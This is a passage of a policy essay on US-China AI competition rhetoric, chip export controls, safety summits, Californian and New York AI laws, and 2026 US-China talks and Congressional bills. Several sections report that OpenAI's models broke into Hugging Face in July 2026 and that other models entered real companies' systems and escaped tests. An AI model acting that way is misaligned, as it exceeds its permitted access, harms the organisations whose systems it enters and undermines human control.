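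Military contractors used the same argument to seek a larger role for AI in the armed forces. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale and Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about China, won large contracts. The warnings may have helped, but the Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved.

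Talk of a race with China was less common in the press than its prominence in Washington suggests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, measured it in two studies. In one, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. In the 125,567 that mentioned AI, they counted descriptions of it as a competition, a source of killer robots, an end to work, or an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common in 2020, with 728 occurrences, about as many as the other three combined. But it appeared in only 1.3% of that year's articles on AI, and its share had peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan.

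The search counted an article if a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would miss articles that described a race in other words, and it counted rivalry between companies as well as between countries. More than a fifth of the occurrences came from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases.

In its first study, of more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, CSET also recorded why people talked about competition, and most were explaining the state of the world. The Americans who cited competition to call for change came mainly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Both counts end before ChatGPT, so they don't show how common race talk is now, but they suggest that its early influence came from a few well-placed speakers rather than from its volume.

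People from all these circles served together on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. They wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the final report in 2021, that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. They also expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* reports that the commission wanted the United States to stay "two generations ahead" of China in chipmaking.

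Schmidt and Work based their case on nearer threats than superintelligence, such as cyberattacks, armed drones, disinformation and surveillance. They also worried about relying on a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, for most advanced chips. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* recommended "targeted disentanglement" in only a few sensitive sectors, continued research with Chinese scientists, and a regular high-level dialogue on AI and other new technologies. Washington acted on the competitive advice first, imposing new chip controls in 2022. It held no formal talks on AI with China until 2024.

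### Denying China chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave the official reasons as China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. At a public briefing six days later, officials gave a broader reason. They said the controls reflected a new policy to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had used those words in a speech the month before.

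The two reasons imply different policies. A government that wants to keep chips out of weapons can stop adding controls once it has dealt with military buyers, but one that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious place to stop. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that such a government meant to hold back their whole economy. The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, then proposed limits on how many chips other countries could buy. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) names India, Singapore and Malaysia among the countries that would have faced caps.

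Neither official reason mentioned AGI. Transformer argues that AGI was still part of the motive. It says that after ChatGPT's release, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. That belief can help explain the later controls, but the first ones came a month before ChatGPT. Transformer's argument about those relies on a WIRED report about the people who prepared them, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the NSCAI, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers.

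If this account is right, people worried about human extinction helped to design a policy of staying ahead of China. The pattern of funding also supports this account. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND, as well as a programme that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have since publicly connected the two concerns, arguing that a lead over China might allow time for safety work. But an official's old job is poor evidence of why he drafted a rule. CSET's staff also didn't all favour race talk. Imbrie and colleagues had warned the year before that it could undermine global cooperation on standards and safety.

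Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Its proposal that the state enter a race for AGI also went beyond the NSCAI's aim of American leadership in a useful and dangerous technology.

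### Selling American technology

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1's success proved Trump right to revoke the order, because Biden had burdened American companies with it without asking whether China would do the same.

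The administration published "America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025, under the slogan "Winning the Race". The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*, and opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". It calls for removing regulations, discouraging states from passing their own, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

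But the administration also wanted to sell chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the administration angered national security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips there. It later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. To him, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

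Two explanations of this reversal contradict each other. Transformer argues that Biden's officials believed the race had a finish line, AGI, and so tried to stop China from reaching it, while several of Trump's advisers did not believe in one. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the belief that AGI was close as "harmful and now effectively proven wrong", a judgement that progress in 2026 has made much harder to defend. Without a finish line, market share becomes the measure of success. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, instead attributes the belief in a finish line to Trump. In his view, Biden saw a race that America could lead but perhaps never win, so it made sense to delay China while working on risks that both countries faced. Werbach argues that Trump saw a race with a winner, so it mattered less who used American technology along the way.

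Transformer's version fits Krishnan's and Sacks's own statements better, while Werbach's fits the language of the Action Plan. The disagreement may arise because "win" can mean two things. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory, for which a country would guard its technology closely, from an economic one, for which it would sell the technology as widely as possible. An official who supports either policy can truthfully say that he wants America to win.

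### One argument, many requests

Transformer's examples, together with the two commissions' reports, show how many different requests the argument has supported.

| Year | Who made the argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | NSCAI | Money for research and chip factories, and talks with China |
| 2022 | Biden administration | No advanced chips for China |
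| 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | A government programme to acquire AGI |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | No compulsory safety tests in California |
| 2025 | Dario Amodei | Tighter chip controls |
| 2025 | Nvidia and David Sacks | More sales of American chips abroad |
| 2025 | OpenAI | More data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

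In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. China has even served as an argument against regulation on the ground that it regulates too much. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia AI, cautioning senators against adopting China's regulations.

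People on both sides of the dispute over chips talked about beating China, so such talk can't explain which side won. Different beliefs about AGI probably mattered, and so did access to officials. Among Trump's leading technology appointees, Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. These connections show who could get a hearing, but not what officials would have decided otherwise.

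Transformer has connections of its own, which it declares. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET and RAND. The foundation supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. A funder that worries about catastrophes has reason to dislike an argument that companies use against safety rules. But the article also criticises policies that the funder's grantees helped to shape. It draws mostly on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a research paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, so the article and the paper shouldn't count as two independent findings.

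The use of the race argument to oppose regulation has received the closest analysis. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, then tests the three assumptions behind the claim.

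- A lead gained by deregulating would last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in 13 months.
- Regulation slows companies down a lot. He replies that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty.
- Going faster without rules makes a country safer. He replies that it also removes protections against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and, eventually, AI that nobody can control.

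His reply about safety is the hardest to dismiss, because an American company's accident would hurt Americans whichever country was ahead. The other two are weaker. The gap in ability can be larger than the gap in test scores, and Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, and requiring a factory to cut pollution is not much like requiring a laboratory to delay a model. If AI spreads within months, American safety rules will also do little to keep others from getting dangerous abilities, although they could still prevent accidents at home.

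Appeals to a race with China don't always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban said that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. To find out how often talk of China changes a result, researchers could compare similar bills whose sponsors did and didn't mention it, or read officials' drafts and minutes for signs that the argument changed someone's position. They can't tell from public speeches, because politicians who have already decided may cite China afterwards as the most persuasive reason.

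### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China wants to be a leader in AI. President Xi Jinping has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in the field. Werbach reports that the government's AI+ plan, published soon after Trump's Action Plan, calls AI "a new focus of international competition". But people dispute the narrower claim that China is racing to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else.

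The AI+ plan, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, is evidence against that claim. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its priority is to spread AI through ordinary industries to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without giving one country permanent control of it. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

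Chinese companies provide evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba among established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. The government's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, also says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", but the five-year plan goes further than the AI+ plan.

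Spending is harder to interpret. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap between Chinese and American spending because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. American companies were still spending far more, putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

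Low spending could also be a result of the chip controls, which makes it weak evidence that China doesn't want to race. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits, and relied on efficient models and software to make up for weaker hardware. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money.

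Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, think AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, robots would be better evidence of a Chinese push towards AGI than giant data centres, and Americans who count only chips could underestimate China's effort.

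The evidence therefore suggests that companies are competing, several of them to build AGI, and that the two governments are competing to lead in AI. It doesn't support the claim that Beijing is running a crash programme to dominate the world through superintelligence. Public plans can't rule out a secret programme, although a very large one would be hard to hide from satellites. The same standard should apply to Washington, which hasn't taken over its country's computing power either. Rendall and colleagues see American chip sales to China as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race. In both countries, companies are pursuing AGI more openly than governments are.

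### The case for staying ahead

There is a good reason to want an American lead in AI even if China isn't racing to superintelligence. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that the leading countries will set the rules for dangerous uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, surveillance and human genetic engineering, and that China is unlikely to cooperate on most of them. Two nearly equal powers that can't agree would be tempted to lower their standards to keep up with each other, while a country far ahead could keep its standards without falling behind.

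According to the report, the greatest risk of a catastrophic AI accident probably comes from China's weak safety culture, despite the government's regulations. Getting other countries to use American AI might therefore reduce the risk more than limited agreements with Beijing would. The report also warns that American talk of existential risk can backfire abroad. Some developing countries suspect that safety rules are meant to keep them from benefiting from AI, and China has encouraged that suspicion. Warnings of extinction could therefore help China win allies, even if they don't name an enemy.

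The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports this case, because a leader who knows that rivals are far behind can be more careful. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it that way. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has sought dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The claim about safety culture also looks weaker since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The premise that Beijing won't cooperate is less certain since the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in 2026.

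A more modest argument for chip controls is that they are insurance in case China begins a serious race later. China might do so once its leaders become convinced that superintelligence is possible, and it would then be too late to stop it from accumulating chips. Someone could accept this argument without believing that China is racing now. However, the benefit of the controls has to be weighed against China's response to them.

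### Reactions in China

China's clearest response so far has been to American chip controls. Chinese companies learned to do more with fewer or weaker chips, and China retaliated. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. This is evidence about the effects of policy more than of rhetoric, because a company that can't buy chips has to adapt regardless of the reason Americans give for the controls.

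There is much less evidence about the effect of this rhetoric. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US government released the Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

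Critics of race talk would predict this effect, in which American hawks weaken the domestic critics of their Chinese opponents. But the evidence is one unnamed person's remark, reported second-hand, and someone talking to an American visitor might have diplomatic reasons to blame Washington. Chinese regulation has also continued. Werbach notes that China has been quicker than the United States to pass AI laws, including requirements for public chatbots, even while its leaders talk about competition. Those laws mostly govern products already in use, so they don't show how the government would treat a call to slow down the most advanced research.

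Xiao Qian, who works at the Tsinghua centre that surveyed Chinese adults about threats to their country, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that race talk makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage. She says it also leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile moves. Something similar happened in Washington in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists on AI cooperation. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers calling for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

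Xiao also describes a danger that could arise even without a race to superintelligence. An AI system might malfunction and damage something in the other country, whose officials would have little time to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. If they had spent years hearing that the other side would do anything to win, they would be more likely to assume an attack. She therefore recommends small steps that don't require either country to stop competing, such as agreeing on what technical terms mean, holding parallel exercises on AI failures, and setting up a way to contact each other when something goes wrong.

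## The record of governments: warnings, safeguards and agreements

While American officials were citing a race with China to justify chip controls and spending, governments were also hearing warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Since 2023, such warnings have preceded an international declaration, several new government institutes, two state laws and an agreement between the United States and China to keep talking about AI. Each of these decisions may have had other causes, so the order of events and the reasons officials gave both matter in judging whether the warnings had an effect.

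### From one sentence to a summit

The path from warning to decision is easiest to follow in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a month after the pause letter and six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom signed the *Statement on AI Risk* six days later. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. In October he quoted the statement on AI risk in the speech in which he announced Britain's AI Safety Institute, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk.

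The taskforce came first, so the statement can't have started British policy. Sunak had also met the company heads before they signed, and he wanted Britain to attract AI companies. But once the statement was out, he cited the hundreds of experts who had signed it to defend a summit on an unfamiliar danger.

The link between the statement and policy is weaker in Brussels. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). But the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and parliamentary committees had voted in May 2023 to add rules for models like GPT-4, both before the statement appeared. Her speech may still have helped those rules survive the final negotiations.

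At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States launched AI safety institutes, the first government bodies set up to test such models. President Biden had just signed an executive order requiring developers to report safety tests of their largest models. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, much as *The Day After* had affected Reagan.

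China's signature on the declaration is the best evidence from this period that warnings of catastrophe can bring rivals together. China signed even though the United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier. But China gave up little by signing, because the declaration was not binding. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, went further. They promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level, though no government could enforce the promise.

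### The retreat of 2025

The politics changed quickly after Trump returned to office. Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), lists the changes. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which 61 countries and blocs, including China, signed. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the international network of such institutes also removed "safety" from its name.

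Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Britain gave a nearly opposite reason for not signing the summit's declaration, complaining that it did too little to address national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept working on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

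Li argues that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability, whereas "security" implies an advantage over someone else. The British institute still studied how advanced AI could cause a disaster after its name changed, which suggests that a new name can matter less than Li's argument implies. But the change was clear at the United Nations in September 2025, when a White House official rejected global governance of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight.

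Campaigners continued their warnings in 2025 with "AI 2027", *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the call to prohibit superintelligence, but policy in Washington moved the other way. The change of president affected policy more than the louder warnings did.

Researchers kept cooperating throughout. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks since 2019 and written a shared glossary of AI terms. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five technical "red lines", including AI copying itself without human approval. Li admits that such work rarely reaches policymakers, partly because the Americans who attend seldom brief Congress. The essay also warned that an official framework for cooperation might not emerge under Trump, but one did within months.

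### A Californian bill and its successors

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft it, according to Bareis and colleagues. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that only federal rules could protect American competitiveness and security. The campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned of losing to China. The legislature passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

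In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it could miss a small model doing something dangerous. He did not rely on arguments about China. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence. Earlier that month he had contrasted "demonstrable" risks with "hypothetical" ones and said he couldn't solve for everything, so the bill's focus on disasters that had not yet happened probably counted against it.

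A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster it aims to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the disaster | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents |
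| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Up to a share of the model's training cost | Up to $1 million per violation |

The second bill, SB 53, uses the term "catastrophic risk" and names a model escaping its developer's control as one of the dangers, so if milder wording helped it to pass, that wording was not in the law itself. However, its duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener built the new bill around their recommendation of transparency. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53.

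The duties, the public argument and the list of supporters all changed at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The lighter duties probably mattered most, since companies had objected mainly to liability and the burden of compliance.

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Before she signed it, Leading the Future, one of the political groups that later joined the backlash against AI safety, had chosen assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, as its first target.

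### The United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was reporting that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, in Washington.

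American statements that week were inconsistent. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, the Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Within hours Xi, standing beside him, said that AI must always remain under human control. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

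On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so it doesn't show that he fears AI far beyond human ability. The American journalist Ben Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese version, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue", as does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese and American versions are otherwise nearly the same.

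The channel could help with the danger that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua described, in which one country mistakes the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Berkowitz notes that neither government has said which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. The agreement does not limit what either country may build.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump had also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Both leaders could accept a vague commitment to human control without accepting the same rules.

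The next day Bessent made a more specific claim. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same sentence he gave a narrower rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone choosing a single target might fall under the first rule but not the second. No written statement from the talks contains either version, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

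Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that this had nothing to do with the military understanding. A shared rule about who gives the order to attack does little to slow a race to superintelligence, though Bessent may be right that competition and the understanding can coexist, as rivalry and arms agreements did in the Cold War.

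Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust.

### Who else would sign

An agreement between the two leading countries could leave others suspicious. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was applying to AI a more general worry raised earlier by Hobson and Corry, that powerful states would present their own interests as those of humanity.

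On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always stay in control. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A G20 agreement would cover the United States, China, India and Russia, countries that matter greatly to any limit on AI. But the G20 usually decides by consensus, which gives every member a reason to ask for weaker wording. Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so slow negotiations could delay that law.

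### The bills before Congress

On 10 September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that US senators might introduce the bill the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

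Between those dates, on 23 September, Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a more radical bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The proposal is close to what the signers of the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* wanted. But Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, describes the bill's supporters as progressive Democrats, whereas the statement's signers came from both left and right.

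Three other bills were under serious discussion by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
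- The MONITOR Act, from the Democrat Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the fears behind extinction warnings. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would give CAISI, whose name included "safety" until 2025, more power over AI development than any government institute had at the time of the Bletchley summit.

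The bill's sponsors have released only a discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to 2 December, and with one Republican backer it is far from a majority. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem. The White House has moved faster on audits. Its AI taskforce told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, even though Trump had said in September that he wanted to leave AI as it was.

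### Warnings or break-ins?

In 2026, AI systems were becoming more capable and doing more of the work of building their successors. That July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and other developers later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Insiders then gave some of the starkest warnings yet.

| Date (2026) | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Policy | Draft House bill would override state AI laws |
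| July | Event | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Warning | AI company employees ask for tools to slow research |
| 8 September | Warning | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 14 September | Policy | Draft Senate bill would also override state laws |
| 19–20 September | Policy | Bessent works on a US-China incident channel |
| 23 September | Warning | Amodei and Altman address the UN Security Council |
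| 25 September | Policy | The United States and China announce the channel |
| 3 November | Event | Republicans lose seats in the midterm elections |
| 19 November to 2 December | Policy | Sponsors release the SAFE AI outline and draft |

The United States and China announced their incident channel two days after Amodei asked the Security Council for a global system of alerts. His speech didn't inspire the channel, since Berkowitz reports that Bessent had focused on it the weekend before the speech, but Amodei's essay earlier that month could have. Roytburg points out that Xi's phrase about human control closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the previous day. Xi didn't need to borrow the phrase from them, because China had used almost the same one in a 2023 proposal on AI governance.

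The break-ins also do not explain why lawmakers stopped trying to override state laws. The House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), came before the attack on Hugging Face, but the Senate draft, which had the same aim, came two months after the attack. The change came later, in bills with different sponsors. Trahan had written the June draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. The midterms, new partners and pressure from the states are all plausible reasons for the change.

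Comparing 2025 with 2026 is more informative, because Trump was president in both years. Warnings were already loud in 2025, when the federal government was removing safeguards. In May 2026, before the break-ins, Trump and Xi talked about AI but signed nothing. After the break-ins, their governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and members of Congress wrote the strongest AI bills so far. This suggests that warnings alone weren't enough, but we can't tell whether the break-ins would have been enough without them, because there was no period with break-ins and no warnings. Years of warnings gave officials a ready explanation when models began escaping from tests, and earlier bills gave them language to adapt.

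Some of the warnings were responses to events. Amodei said the Hugging Face break-in was one reason he changed his mind about slowing down. An official who listened to him was reacting to the break-in as well as to his words, and comparing dates cannot separate the two influences.

The sponsors themselves mainly cite events to explain their proposal, and none of them mentions extinction. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. Don Beyer cites "recent AI incidents" and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy mentions neither and compares safety checks to homework.

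As with talk of China, the reasons politicians give in public may not be their real ones. Beyer began a machine learning degree in 2022, so the break-ins can't have created his interest, though they may have made it easier for him to find a Republican partner. Records of what each sponsor was planning before July would be better evidence of their motives.

### Do warnings steer law towards speculative harms?

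Some critics think extinction warnings have already had too much influence. Bareis and colleagues write that the story of catastrophic AI is shaping policy and creating "political lock-in effects". They call SB 1047 alarmist and quote a description of it as concerned with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They also report other critics' view that such proposals steer American debate away from harms AI causes now.

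Their own research doesn't test that view. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk, selected from 233 search results, and looked at how the papers defined AI, estimated probabilities and described the conditions in which AI develops. They found that almost none discussed practical conditions such as chip supplies, investment or politics. This is a serious criticism of the papers, because a forecast that leaves out chips and money can easily be wrong. But the review didn't examine what legislators did, and its search ended in September 2024, before SB 1047's narrower successors existed.

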